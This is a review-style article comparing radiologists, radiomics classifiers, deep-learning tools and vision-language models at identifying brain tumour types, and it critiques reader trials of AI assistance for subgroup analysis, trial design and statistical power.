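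Gliomas with several foci can be mistaken for metastases. Radiologists recognised three such gliomas in the Finnish series and reported another three or four as metastases. These were their only errors in the 29 patients with several lesions, so they were right whenever they suggested something other than metastasis. The features that Müller and colleagues measured might help, since more of a patient's lesions fail to enhance in glioblastoma than in metastasis, and some glioblastoma lesions are connected by abnormal tissue that shows only on T2-weighted images.

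Medical history was a stronger clue than lesion count. Of the patients with metastasis, 29 (56%) already had a known cancer, compared with four (5%) of those with glioma, so a known cancer multiplies the odds of metastasis rather than glioma by about eleven. Software that analyses only the scan lacks this information.

### How often radiologists are right

The Finnish reports gave the correct tumour group for 129 of the 150 patients (86%). For the 108 with brain tissue, the paper gives an accuracy of 0.86 for separating glioma from everything else, 0.89 for metastasis and 0.99 for lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells that can start in the brain. The underlying counts, again worked back from the percentages, vary more between tumour types.

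| Tumour | Patients | Named correctly | Times reports suggested it | Suggestions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 77 | 66 (86%) | 70 | 66 (94%) |
| Metastasis | 16 | 14 (88%) | 24 | 14 (58%) |
| Lymphoma | 9 | 8 (89%) | 8 | 8 (100%) |

Of the 24 reports that suggested metastasis, 10 were wrong, and at least eight of those ten tumours were gliomas. Accuracy for metastasis was still 0.89 because metastases were rare in the group. Never suggesting metastasis would have been correct for 92 of the 108 patients, an accuracy of 0.85.

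The 58% would probably be higher in everyday practice, since surgeons take brain tissue mainly when the diagnosis is in doubt. The 88% is based on only 16 patients, with a 95% interval of 61% to 98%. Neuroradiologists did not do significantly better than general radiologists, but the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.

### Software trained on glioblastoma and metastasis

Most software for naming the tumour type uses radiomics. A program measures many features of an outlined tumour, such as its shape and texture, and a statistical model learns which combinations of features go with which tumour type. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 39 studies of such models, with 11,558 patients, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*.

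| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma or metastasis, internal validation | 88.9% | 83.0% |
| Glioblastoma or metastasis, outside hospitals | 83.8% | 80.7% |

Sensitivity was 5 points lower at outside hospitals, and specificity was 2 points lower. These differences don't cleanly measure how one model's performance changes at a new hospital, because only some studies test their models elsewhere and those studies may differ from the rest. An older meta-analysis that Sirén and colleagues cite put both sensitivity and specificity at 84% for separating glioma from metastasis.

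These figures are only roughly comparable with the radiologists' results, although they look similar. The radiologists could choose any diagnosis and had the referral, while the software chose between two options and usually needed someone to outline the tumour first.

Applying the outside-hospital figures to the Finnish patients with one lesion shows what they could mean in practice. With 31 metastases and 75 gliomas, between 64% and 67% of the software's "metastasis" answers would be correct, depending on which tumour the sensitivity refers to, a detail that Yesil does not give. About a third of those patients would be sent to look for a cancer elsewhere when they had a glioma. (This treats all the gliomas as glioblastomas, which some were not.)

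Models do worse when they must also consider lymphoma. In those studies, they correctly named 84.4% of glioblastomas, 75.0% of lymphomas and 70.6% of metastases. Some drop is expected, because a guess among three tumour types is right only a third of the time. A doctor looking at a new tumour has to consider lymphoma too, so these studies are closer to the real task.

Small studies can give much higher scores. *MRI Deep Learning for Differentiating Glioblastoma, IDH Wild-type* describes an earlier model, developed on 47 glioblastomas, 37 lymphomas and 37 metastases, that separated lymphoma from the other two with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98. Training used 70% of the patients, which left only about 36 for testing, all from the same collection, and according to the paper the result is too high. The paper's own models, which separate glioblastoma from lymphoma, scored 0.83 and 0.84 on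 patients enrolled prospectively.

### Accuracy by class

Studies usually report one overall accuracy for programs that choose among many tumour types. *Deep learning classifies brain tumors on single MRI scans* (Yee, 2021) describes a network from Washington University in St. Louis that chose among six tumour types and healthy scans. It was right on 93.4% of 361 test scans from its own hospital, but sensitivity for the individual classes ranged from 81% to 100%. It also scored 92% on 348 outside scans, but these showed only high-grade and low-grade gliomas, so they did not test how well it recognises metastases or meningiomas from another hospital.

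The 2022 paper *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Brain Tumor Diagnosis* reports that a larger network, trained on scans from 37,871 patients, classified tumours better than neuroradiologists did. Sirén and colleagues report that its overall sensitivity varied from 0.73 to 0.89 depending on the test data.

*PhyDCM* (2026) describes an open-source program that classifies single MRI images, and reports an accuracy of 93.33% across three public image collections. An overall figure like this can hide large differences between classes. The counts for three of the classes are given below.

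| Class | Main test set | Outside collection |
|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 243 of 254 (96%) | 311 of 400 (78%) |
| Meningioma | 246 of 306 (80%) | 315 of 400 (79%) |
| No tumour | 137 of 140 (98%) | 400 of 400 (100%) |

The program misclassified one in five meningioma images on its main test set, about four and a half times its error rate for glioma. On the outside collection, its glioma score fell by 18 points, while its meningioma score barely changed. Its scores of 98% and 100% on images without a tumour raise the average on both sets, but they are irrelevant when a doctor already knows there is a tumour.

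A similar network, described in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026), did better. It correctly classified 95% of glioma images, 93% of meningioma images and all 626 images of pituitary tumours, which grow in a gland below the brain. It most often confused glioma with meningioma, making 16 errors in each direction. The paper suggests that some of these images came from the edge of a tumour, where a meningioma's attachment to the membrane is out of view. A radiologist would look for the attachment on the next slice.

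These scores on single images are hard to generalise to patients. Neighbouring slices of one tumour look nearly identical, so if slices from one patient are in both the training and test sets, a program can score well by recognising a tumour from its training data. A program that reads one slice also cannot count the lesions in the rest of the brain. The four classes in this test were glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour, so the program would misclassify any metastasis.

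### General language and vision models

Chatbots that accept images can also try to name a tumour without special training. Tests of GPT-4-generation models mostly used written descriptions. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance* (2026) cites an accuracy of 73% for GPT-4 working from real radiology reports on brain tumours. It also cites an accuracy as low as 16% for language models on central nervous system tumours, from a study that used published quiz cases.

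The same paper tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 127 tumours confirmed by tissue diagnosis, chosen to include many rare types. GPT-4o's first answer was right in 44.9% of cases and Claude's in 50.4%, compared with 69.3% for two board-certified neuroradiologists and 48.0% for three trainees. Both models were right on nearly 90% of glioblastomas and about 80% of grade 2 and 3 astrocytomas (a kind of glioma), but on only 6 of 15 lymphomas (40%).

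The models, unlike the doctors, received a neuroradiologist's structured report describing each tumour's size, shape, enhancement and location, so this was mostly a test of reasoning from an expert's description. The overall score also depends heavily on the mix of cases. Glioblastomas made up 15 of the 127 cases. If they had made up half, with the other types in the same proportions to one another, Claude's accuracy would have been about two thirds.

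Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, gave newer models only the images. They used 45 glioblastomas and 45 metastases from four hospitals, all confirmed by tissue, and asked each model to answer "glioblastoma", "metastasis" or "unsure". The scans were private, which lowers the risk that they were in the models' training data. The first two columns show how often the model was right, with "unsure" counted as wrong. The other two come from the post-contrast T1 images.

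| Model | Correct, post-contrast T1 | Correct, T2 | Answer changed when the two diagnoses swapped places in the question | Diagnosis given with the tumour slices removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 63% | 7% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 52% | 6% | 27% |
| MedGemma 27B | 64% | 48% | 59% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 60% | 46% | 14% | 31% |

Gemini and GPT-5.4 did about as well on the post-contrast images as two radiomics classifiers, which scored 71% and 77% on the same 90 patients. The confidence intervals were 72% to 89% for Gemini and 62% to 81% for GPT-5.4. The general models reached that level with far less help, since the classifiers were trained on other patients in the group and used outlines drawn by experts. On T2 images the classifiers did better, scoring 78% and 79%.

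The last column shows the most worrying results. Khoramfar and colleagues removed every slice that showed the tumour or its swelling, and Gemini still named a tumour type for more than half of the patients. A neuroradiologist who looked at 30 of these scans answered "unsure" every time. Even when explicitly told to choose "unsure" if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis in 20% of the post-contrast cases.

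Reversing the order of the slices in post-contrast images also changed GPT-5.4's diagnosis for 6% of patients and Gemini's for 11%. MedGemma was the least stable of the four models, even though Google trained it specifically on medical material. A hospital could check for this by running every case twice, with the slices in a different order the second time, and discarding answers that differ.

A model that does well on one pair of tumour types may do poorly on another. On post-contrast images from 100 BraTS patients, half with high-grade and half with low-grade glioma, GPT-5.4 was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Qwen, the weakest of the four models at separating glioblastoma from metastasis, scored 73%.

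A broader test found a similar gap between detecting a tumour and naming its type. *NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on public brain images of tumours, stroke, multiple sclerosis and other conditions. The models recognised tumours more reliably than any other disease, but were much less accurate at naming the subtype. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat did best overall.

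### Results by size and for glioma with several foci

Khoramfar and colleagues report one accuracy for all 90 patients and do not break it down by tumour type, lesion size or number of lesions. Gemini's 80% could therefore mean that it recognised every glioblastoma and only 27 of the 45 metastases, or the reverse. The Finnish series reports patients with several lesions separately, but it measured the accuracy of radiologists, not AI, and gives no results by tumour size.

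Lesion size probably affects how well AI identifies the tumour type, as well as how well it detects the lesion. A 6 mm lesion is often too small to have a dead core or much visible structure, so a classifier has fewer features to use. Metastases are also usually smaller than glioblastomas, so a classifier could score well by calling small lesions metastases and large ones glioblastomas. It would then fail on a large single metastasis, where doctors most need help.

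To detect this, researchers would have to compare the two tumour types within the same size band and publish the counts for each. Chirica, Onicescu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based MRI Segmentation in Glioblastoma and Single Brain Metastasis*, used a commercial outlining tool to measure tumour volumes in 84 patients with glioblastoma and 39 with a single metastasis, as a possible aid to diagnosis. Because they have a volume for every patient, they could report accuracy by size with little extra work, though splitting the 39 metastases by size would leave very small groups.

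Glioma with several foci is harder to study because it is uncommon. If software named about 80% of these tumours correctly, researchers would need around 60 of them to measure that to within 10 percentage points either way. The Finnish hospital found six or seven among 150 patients, so a study that took patients as they arrived would need roughly 1,400 patients and several hospitals working together. It is quicker to collect the cases deliberately, as Müller and colleagues did for their comparison with multiple metastases. Running a classifier on a set like theirs would show whether it mistakes these gliomas for metastases, but not how often a "metastasis" answer is right in an ordinary clinic, where metastases far outnumber gliomas among patients with several lesions.

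## A reader trial that measured benefit by tumour type, size and number

Ruffle and colleagues measured whether radiologists do better after seeing AI software's answers, and how the improvement varied with tumour type, lesion size and number of lesions, in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, a trial from December 2025. Tests on stored scans can show that software beats radiologists on some kinds of tumour, but not whether its answers help them.

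### How the trial worked

Eleven consultant radiologists (fully qualified specialists) with 5 to 20 years of experience took part, from six large London hospitals. They used a patient's T1, T2 and FLAIR scans to predict whether any tumour would enhance after a gadolinium injection. They had help from the UCL team's nnU-Net model, which makes the same prediction from the same three sequences.

Each radiologist read 100 of the 1,109 scans kept out of the model's training. The researchers drew 50 at random from the scans with enhancing tumour and 50 from those without. They told the radiologists that about half the scans would show enhancement, but gave them no medical history or earlier scans.

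The radiologists read all 100 scans without help, then read them again within the same week with the model's prediction on the screen. Both times they answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They never saw the post-contrast images.

The trial produced 1,100 pairs of readings on 564 different scans. Only 117 scans in the pool had no enhancing tumour, so the radiologists read each one nearly five times on average. They read most of the 447 enhancing scans just once.

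### Overall results

| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the model | Model alone | Model with radiologists' input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.824 | 0.841 |
| Sensitivity | 0.798 | 0.893 | 0.920 | 0.910 |
| Specificity | 0.515 | 0.567 | 0.727 | 0.779 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.729 | 0.837 | 0.908 | 0.914 |
| Time per scan | 45.6 s | 30.6 s | 4.1 s | 4.1 s |

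With the model's help, eight of the eleven radiologists became more accurate, one stayed the same and two got slightly worse. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.729 to 0.837. This measure uses the radiologists' confidence ratings as well as their answers, so it doesn't depend on how readily they say yes, and its rise is good evidence that the model gave them useful information.

The readers also became better at judging their own answers. Their average confidence rose from 7.09 to 7.61 when they were right and fell from 6.39 to 6.12 when they were wrong.

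Ruffle and colleagues also tested the reverse arrangement, using a formula to combine the radiologist's answer with the model's on scans where the model was uncertain. This raised the model's balanced accuracy by 1.7 points, mostly by removing false alarms. The paper gives each of the model's ten accuracy figures, with and without this input, a confidence interval of exactly 5 points either side. Intervals calculated from the data would vary between figures, so these don't help in judging whether the 1.7-point gain is more than chance.

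Half of each radiologist's scans showed enhancement, so the radiologists' accuracy should equal the average of their sensitivity and specificity. That average is 0.657 without the model and 0.730 with it, but the reported accuracies are 0.698 and 0.743. The figures may differ because the team calculated sensitivity and specificity with a separate statistical package for studies with several readers.

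Ruffle and colleagues give different figures for the same unaided readings in their study of the model: a sensitivity of 0.749 and a specificity of 0.647, which do average 0.698. For the aided readings, the trial's precision (0.714) and F1 score (0.760), which combines precision with sensitivity, imply a sensitivity of about 0.81 and a specificity of about 0.67.

On these corrected figures, the model's help raised the radiologists' sensitivity by about 6 points and their specificity by about 3. On the figures in the table, it raised them by 9.5 and 5 points. On both sets of figures, the radiologists improved about twice as much on scans that enhanced as on scans that didn't.

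### When the model and the radiologists disagree

The study of the model also compared its answers with the radiologists' majority vote on the 564 scans. The first row below comes from the paper, and the second was calculated by subtraction from the totals.

| | Model right, radiologists wrong | Radiologists right, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 447 scans with enhancing tumour | 79 | 14 |
| 117 scans without | 30 | 20 |

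The model was right in 85% of the disagreements on enhancing scans and 60% of those on other scans. A radiologist who follows its advice to the same extent on both kinds of scan will therefore gain more on the enhancing ones.

Suppose a radiologist follows the model in a fixed share of the cases where the two disagree, with no sense of which of them is right. Cases where both are right or both are wrong make no difference, which leaves a simple formula:

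gain in accuracy = share followed × (model's accuracy − radiologist's accuracy)

In the trial, radiologists gained 4.5 points, about 36% of the 12.6-point difference between them and the model. A radiologist who could tell good advice from bad would gain more than this formula predicts.

The formula implies that better radiologists gain less from the same model. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that, among 227 radiologists, those who were more accurate unaided tended to improve less with AI help. The average gain in accuracy with AI was only 0.52 points. Chance can produce part of such a pattern, because people who score well by luck the first time tend to improve less the second time.

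Ruffle and colleagues claim, based on their own readers, that experience helps radiologists use AI. Years of experience predicted accuracy significantly with the model's help (R² = 0.378) but not without it (R² = 0.156). But these values correspond to correlations of 0.61 and 0.39, and eleven radiologists are too few to show that the two differ.

### What the trial reports about subgroups

Ruffle and colleagues describe three patterns in how much the model helped:

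- **Tumour type:** accuracy and confidence rose most for meningioma, metastasis and glioma before surgery.
- **Size:** accuracy rose more for lesions between 0.5 and 10 cm³ than for smaller or larger ones.
- **Number:** accuracy and confidence rose more for patients with a single lesion than for patients with several.

The paper plots these results, but its text gives no accuracy figure or confidence interval for any subgroup and reports no test for interaction. The subgroup results were not among the trial's stated primary or secondary outcomes, which covered the change in accuracy, confidence, reading time and agreement between readers.

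The size bands also differ between outcomes. The description of accuracy uses cut-offs of 0.5 and 10 cm³, while the description of confidence highlights lesions over 5 cm³. Cut-offs fixed in advance would be the same for both outcomes.

Another analysis in the paper found no clear pattern of this kind. Ruffle and colleagues used a program to place every tumour on a two-dimensional map, with tumours of similar size, shape and position close together. If the model had helped more with certain kinds of lesion, the radiologists' improvements should have clustered in parts of the map.

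### Tumour type

All 100 meningiomas and all 70 metastases in the pool enhanced, so the correct answer for these patients was always yes. Anything that makes radiologists say yes more often will raise their accuracy on these tumours, whether or not it gives them useful information.

Suppose a useless program marked enhancing tumour on every scan, and radiologists responded by changing 36% of their "no" answers to "yes". Their sensitivity would rise from 0.749 to about 0.84 and their specificity would fall from 0.647 to about 0.41. Overall accuracy would drop by 7 points, but accuracy on meningioma and metastasis would rise by 9, so the program would look very helpful if judged on those two tumours alone.

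The real model was of some use, because specificity rose as well as sensitivity. But the same effect could still decide which tumour types seem to benefit most. The table shows roughly how many readings the random draw implies. Its last column shows the expected gain in accuracy if the model raised sensitivity by 6.3 points and specificity by 2.7 for every tumour type.

| Tumour group | Readings of enhancing scans | Readings of non-enhancing scans | Expected gain in accuracy |
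|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma | 55 | 0 | 6.3 points |
| Metastasis | 39 | 0 | 6.3 points |
| Glioma before surgery | 383 | 291 | 4.7 points |
| Glioma after surgery | 62 | 207 | 3.5 points |
| Children's tumours | 11 | 52 | 3.3 points |

The top three groups are the three that Ruffle and colleagues name as gaining most, so the mix of enhancing and non-enhancing scans would produce the ranking they report even if tumour type made no difference. The trial's published gains of 9.5 and 5.2 points give the same order.

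The calculation assumes that the subgroup charts show plain accuracy. If they show balanced accuracy, the mix of scans would still explain why meningioma and metastasis gained the most, but not why glioma gained more before surgery than after it.

The samples are also small. A gain of 6.3 points is a net change of three or four answers among the 55 meningioma readings, and of two or three among the 39 metastasis readings. Following the model in 36% of disagreements implies that about one answer in eight changed between the two readings. At that rate, the standard error of the gain would be about 5 points for meningioma and 6 for metastasis, and the two gains would have to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

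The paper also charts each radiologist's accuracy on each tumour type. Radiologists read an average of five meningiomas and three or four metastases each, so one changed answer moves a radiologist's accuracy on either type by 20 percentage points or more.

Even a real gain on meningioma might make little difference in a hospital. Meningiomas nearly always enhance, so a radiologist who recognises one on the non-contrast images can already predict that it probably will. The trial made enhancement harder to predict by withholding the medical history and telling the radiologists to expect it in only half the scans.

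### Lesion size

The size result has a similar weakness. Scans without enhancing tumour have no enhancing volume, so the bands above 0.5 cm³ should contain only enhancing scans, where the right answer is always yes. The useless program would raise accuracy in both bands, but more in the band where radiologists miss more tumours. If radiologists recognised 70% of the middle band and 95% of the largest unaided, changing 36% of their wrong answers would add about 11 points in the middle band and 2 points in the largest.

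The smallest lesions offer a better test. Radiologists probably miss many of them, so the gain there should be large if the model simply made them more likely to answer yes. Ruffle and colleagues report only a marginal change, which would suggest that the radiologists were responding to what the model marked. However, they do not state whether the band under 0.5 cm³ includes scans with a volume of zero. If it does, extra false alarms on those scans could also have kept the gain small.

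A model that gives useful information should also help most with medium-sized tumours. By the formula above, the gain is largest where the model is much more accurate than the radiologist. The radiologist is probably already right about very large tumours, and the model itself often fails on tiny ones. Ruffle and colleagues traced 105 of the model's 260 failures to tumours with less than 0.5 cm³ of enhancing tissue.

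The accuracy figures below are invented, but the share of advice followed is the trial's 36%.

| Enhancing volume | Radiologist alone | Model alone | Gain with the model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 cm³ | 45% | 55% | 3.6 points |
| 0.5 to 10 cm³ | 70% | 93% | 8.3 points |
| Over 10 cm³ | 95% | 99% | 1.4 points |

Radiologists may also follow the model less often on tiny lesions, because a mark a few voxels wide is easy to dismiss as noise. The trial's results do not separate these explanations. To separate them, Ruffle and colleagues would have to publish, for each size band, how often the model was right and how often the radiologists changed their answers.

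Radiologists' confidence rose most for lesions over 5 cm³, although their accuracy hardly changed for those over 10 cm³. This is harmless if they were already right and the model agreed with them, but it would be a problem if the model also made them surer of their wrong answers on large tumours. Across the whole trial, the model made them less sure of their wrong answers, but the paper does not report confidence in right and wrong answers separately for each size.

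Size and tumour type are probably also correlated, since metastases tend to be smaller than gliomas. A trial that finds little benefit on tiny lesions but a clear benefit on metastases may therefore have few metastasis scans with a tiny total volume. An analysis that included both factors could check this, but with about 39 readings of metastases it would have little power.

### Number of lesions

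Under the rule described earlier, a scan counts as having multiple lesions if the enhancement has at least three separate parts, or two parts with the larger making up less than 80% of its volume. The study of the model sorts the remaining scans by shape. A well-circumscribed single lesion is compact and close to a sphere, an infiltrative one is far from a sphere or has deep indentations, and an irregular one falls in between.

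The rule for multiple lesions can give a different result from a doctor's count. It counts a patient with two metastases, 20 mm and 10 mm across, as having a single lesion, because the larger one makes up 89% of the total volume. The rule also sets no minimum size for a part, so it counts one large glioblastoma with two separate specks of enhancement as multiple lesions.

The question the radiologists answered also limits what this result can show. They had to say whether anything on the scan would enhance, so recognising one lesion was enough. Suppose a radiologist has a 50% chance of recognising each lesion as one that will enhance, independently of the others. The radiologist would then be right half the time on a scan with one such lesion but 97% of the time on a scan with five, which leaves the model almost no room to improve the answer.

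A patient with five metastases has the most to gain from software that finds the lesions a doctor has overlooked. The trial could not measure that benefit, because the radiologists did not mark individual lesions. The weaker effect for multiple lesions is therefore believable for the yes-or-no question, but it is no reason to expect AI to help less in planning radiosurgery.

### The order of the readings

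Ruffle and colleagues call the trial a randomised crossover study, but only the order of the scans was random, and every radiologist read without the model first. In most crossover trials, half the participants get the intervention first and half get it second, so that any effect of practice cancels out.

The team chose this order because a radiologist who had already seen the model's prediction might remember it when reading the same scan without help. The concern is reasonable, but the fixed order creates another problem, because by the second reading the radiologists had seen every scan once within the past week and had done the task 100 times.

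The reading times are the most doubtful result for this reason. Familiarity may explain part of the fall from 45.6 to 30.6 seconds. The radiologists sped up for every tumour type, lesion size and shape, as they would with practice, but a real time saving from the model could produce the same pattern.

This objection applies less to accuracy. The radiologists never saw the post-contrast images, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Remembering their first answers could have made them reluctant to change their minds, and the measured benefit would then be too small. But a second look can improve accuracy without any software, and the trial had no group that read the scans twice unaided.

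### What the authors say about the limits

Ruffle and colleagues do not rely on the subgroup results, which they do not mention in the abstract or conclusion. They list limitations including the small number of children, the imperfect model and the modest number of radiologists.

The researchers considered recruiting twice as many radiologists and giving each half as many scans, but kept to 100 each to get a reasonable number from every hospital and tumour type. The choice made no difference to the subgroups, because either plan gives 1,100 readings, and about 39 of them would be of metastases if scans were drawn at random. Setting a quota for each tumour type would have fixed the problem of too few readings of the rarer types.

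The researchers who studied the model also acknowledge that the task is outside a radiologist's normal training. On ordinary post-contrast scans, radiologists perform much better to begin with and make different mistakes.

Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues published the study of the model in a journal in September 2026 as *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence*. The reader trial seems to be available only as a preprint, and there seems to be no published critique of its subgroup results.

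### How to design a follow-up

A follow-up trial would need scans without the finding for every tumour type, so that it could measure false alarms as well as detection. Non-enhancing metastases are too rare for this, so it would make more sense for radiologists to look for metastases on post-contrast scans from cancer patients, some of whom have none, as in the collection Topff and colleagues put together. For meningioma, the comparison scans could come from people who had an MRI for headaches or another common reason and had no tumour.

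The researchers should also decide in advance how many scans of each type and size to include. If one answer in eight changes between readings, detecting a 10-point difference in benefit between two tumour types with 80% power takes about 200 readings of each type. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. These figures treat every reading as independent, so a real trial would need more. Twenty radiologists could supply 200 readings of metastases by reading ten scans each, provided most of the scans differed between radiologists.

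Meningiomas and metastases should cover the same range of sizes, or a difference in size could again look like a difference between tumour types. The main analysis should treat volume as a continuous measurement and include an interaction test specified before the trial starts.

Each radiologist could read half the scans with the software and half without, then swap after several weeks. Different radiologists would start with different halves. This design would also allow a fair measurement of reading time, which the London trial could not provide.

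For patients with several lesions, the radiologists should mark each lesion they see, so that the researchers can count how many they find with and without help, and how many false marks they accept. The number of lesions should come from an expert's count on the post-contrast scan, with a stated minimum size, not from the number of separate patches in an outline.

The researchers should also publish the counts for each subgroup, including how often the software was right, how often the radiologists followed it when it was wrong, and how many answers changed in each direction. Readers could then run the interaction tests and combine the results with those of other trials.

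## Other reader studies of who and what gains from AI help

Unlike the London trial, other studies have counted individual lesions. They used post-contrast scans, on which a radiologist can check a mark by eye.

Few such experiments have covered brain tumours. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, published up to February 2024, in which radiologists diagnosed cancer with and without AI. Only one was about brain tumours. In the 23 studies that they could combine, AI help raised sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. The median study had between five and six readers, and the reviewers had concerns about bias in half of the studies.

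### A metastasis detector tested with ten radiologists

Meiqi Hua and colleagues at a university hospital in Baoding, China, published a larger brain study in *Academic Radiology* in March 2026. They developed a metastasis detector on scans from 950 patients, keeping 270 of them for internal testing, and then tested it on 423 patients outside that group. Ten radiologists took part, four of them junior, according to Yee's *AI model improves detection of brain metastases on MRI*. The figures below are from Hall (2026), *MRI Study*.

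| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with the software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions found, all sizes | 68.5% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
| Lesions found, 3 mm or smaller | 53.5% | 87% | not given |
| Lesions found in the insula | 45% | 88% | not given |
| Specificity | not given | 95.5% | 84.5% |
| Reading time per case | 143.9 s | 99.5 s | not given |

The insula is a fold of the brain's surface hidden deep in its side.

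The software alone found more lesions than the radiologists did with its help, so the radiologists must have dismissed correct marks on at least 6.7% of all the lesions. They also dismissed most of the false alarms, which reduced the rate of false positives from 15.5% for the software alone to 4.5%.

The radiologists closed 78% of the gap between their own sensitivity and the software's, while those in the London trial closed 36% of the gap in accuracy. This is likely because the first group could check each mark by looking for the bright dot underneath it on the post-contrast scan, but the London radiologists had no way to check the model's prediction.

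Sensitivity rose by 33.5 points for the tiniest lesions and 23.1 points overall, so the software seems to help most with small lesions. But the radiologists also missed more of them to begin with. The gain has two parts:

gain in sensitivity = share missed without help × share of those misses recovered

Working alone, the radiologists missed 46.5% of the smallest lesions and 31.5% of all lesions. With the software, they found 72% of the smallest lesions they had missed, 73% of all missed lesions, and 78% of those missed in the insula. Sensitivity rose by more percentage points for the smallest lesions because the radiologists had missed a larger share of them on their own, and the software helped them find about the same proportion of missed lesions in both groups.

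A hospital should not expect the same 23-point gain, because the gain depends on how many lesions its radiologists find without AI. By the same formula, radiologists who find 85% of lesions unaided would gain about 11 points if AI helped them find the same share of the lesions they miss.

Neither Hall nor Yee gives the order of the readings or the time between them. If the radiologists read without help first, practice could explain some of the 31% time saving. An expert panel decided which lesions were real, and the study did not cover every type of brain metastasis.

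### Sharper images and small lesions

AI can also help without marking lesions. The program in *Deep learning-based image enhancement for improved black blood imaging in brain metastasis* only removes noise from the scan. Two neuroradiologists, with 14 and 15 years of experience, read standard and denoised versions of 247 patients' scans in random order, in two sessions at least two weeks apart. The main analysis covers 193 of these patients, who had 281 metastases. The table combines the two readers' results, so each lesion counts twice.

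| Lesion size | Found on standard images | Found on sharpened images | Gain | Misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 mm | 169 of 246 (69%) | 192 of 246 (78%) | 9 points | 23 of 77 (30%) |
| 5 to 10 mm | 164 of 192 (85%) | 174 of 192 (91%) | 5 points | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| 10 mm or more | 110 of 124 (89%) | 115 of 124 (93%) | 4 points | 5 of 14 (36%) |

Only the gain for lesions under 5 mm was statistically significant (p = 0.03, against 0.17 and 0.28 for the larger groups). The paper reports no test of whether the gain differed by lesion size, but a rough test based on the published p-values gives p-values of about 0.5 for the smallest group against the middle one and 0.35 for the smallest against the largest. The study is therefore good evidence that sharpening helps with small lesions, but weak evidence that it doesn't help with larger ones. As with the Baoding detector, the share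 of misses recovered hardly changed with lesion size.

The study cannot show what happens in patients with more than ten metastases, because the researchers excluded all 50 such patients from the 181 they first selected.

### Small and single metastases in routine reports

Roh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Report-Level Impact of DL Assistance on Teleradiology Quality Support for Brain Metastases*, studied routine reports instead of a staged reading. Their hospital in South Korea sends some scans to outside radiologists, and in April 2025 it gave those radiologists an AI tool for detecting metastases. They compared 286 patients scanned in the three months before that with 314 in the three months after. Ten radiologists wrote the reports, one per scan, and a report counted as correct if it correctly stated whether the patient had metastases.

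Sensitivity rose from 77.7% to 90.8% and specificity from 82.3% to 90.8%. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the rise in sensitivity, but calculating it from the counts gives about 0.008, which is still significant.

| Patients with metastases | Recognised before | Recognised after |
|---|---|---|
| One metastasis | 50 of 67 (75%) | 83 of 91 (91%) |
| Several metastases | 23 of 27 (85%) | 25 of 28 (89%) |
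| Largest lesion 5 mm or less | 52 of 70 (74%) | 81 of 88 (92%) |
| Largest lesion over 5 mm | 21 of 24 (88%) | 27 of 31 (87%) |

The gain was significant for patients with one metastasis and for those whose largest lesion was 5 mm or less, but not for patients with several metastases or those whose largest lesion was over 5 mm. Interaction tests calculated from the counts give p-values of about 0.25 for number of metastases and 0.09 for lesion size, so chance could explain both differences. Both differences may also reflect a single effect, because the largest of several lesions tends to be bigger than a lone one.

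The result for number of lesions agrees with the London trial's, probably for the same reason, since a report that mentions only one of a patient's six metastases still counts as correct. Roh and colleagues could not match individual lesions because the reports were free text.

Readers' lesion counts are a more direct test. In *Deep learning-based metastasis detection in patients with lung cancer*, readers' counts differed from the reference by an average of 0.28 lesions per patient without the software and 0.16 with it. The range containing 95% of the differences barely narrowed, from about 2.6 lesions either side of the average to about 2.5. The software slightly reduced the average error but left most of the large miscounts in individual patients.

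### Time saved in outlining and reporting

Doctors who plan radiosurgery also have to outline each lesion, and AI mostly saves time on this task. *Randomized multi-reader evaluation of automated detection and segmentation of brain tumors* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of VBrain. Nine medical professionals outlined the tumours of ten patients with and without the software, in sessions six weeks apart. Five patients had metastases, three had meningiomas and two had acoustic neuromas, which are benign tumours on the nerve for hearing and balance.

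AI help raised sensitivity from 82.6% to 91.3% (p = 0.030). Those percentages fit 19 and 21 lesions out of 23, so the typical reader may have found only two more. Agreement between the readers' outlines rose from a Dice score of 0.86 to 0.90, and the median time saving was 30.8%. The published summary pools the three tumour types, and separate results would have meant little because there were only three meningiomas. Three of the nine readers also set the reference outlines, so the reference was not independent of the readers being tested.

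Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, chose a more balanced set of 30 patients, ten each with meningioma, metastasis and vestibular schwannoma (the current name for acoustic neuroma). Two neuroradiologists wrote reports, and a neurosurgeon and a radiation oncologist outlined the tumours. All four worked with the software first and without it three weeks later. Any benefit from practice should have favoured the unaided session, so this order makes the time savings more believable. Several of the researchers work for the software's developer.

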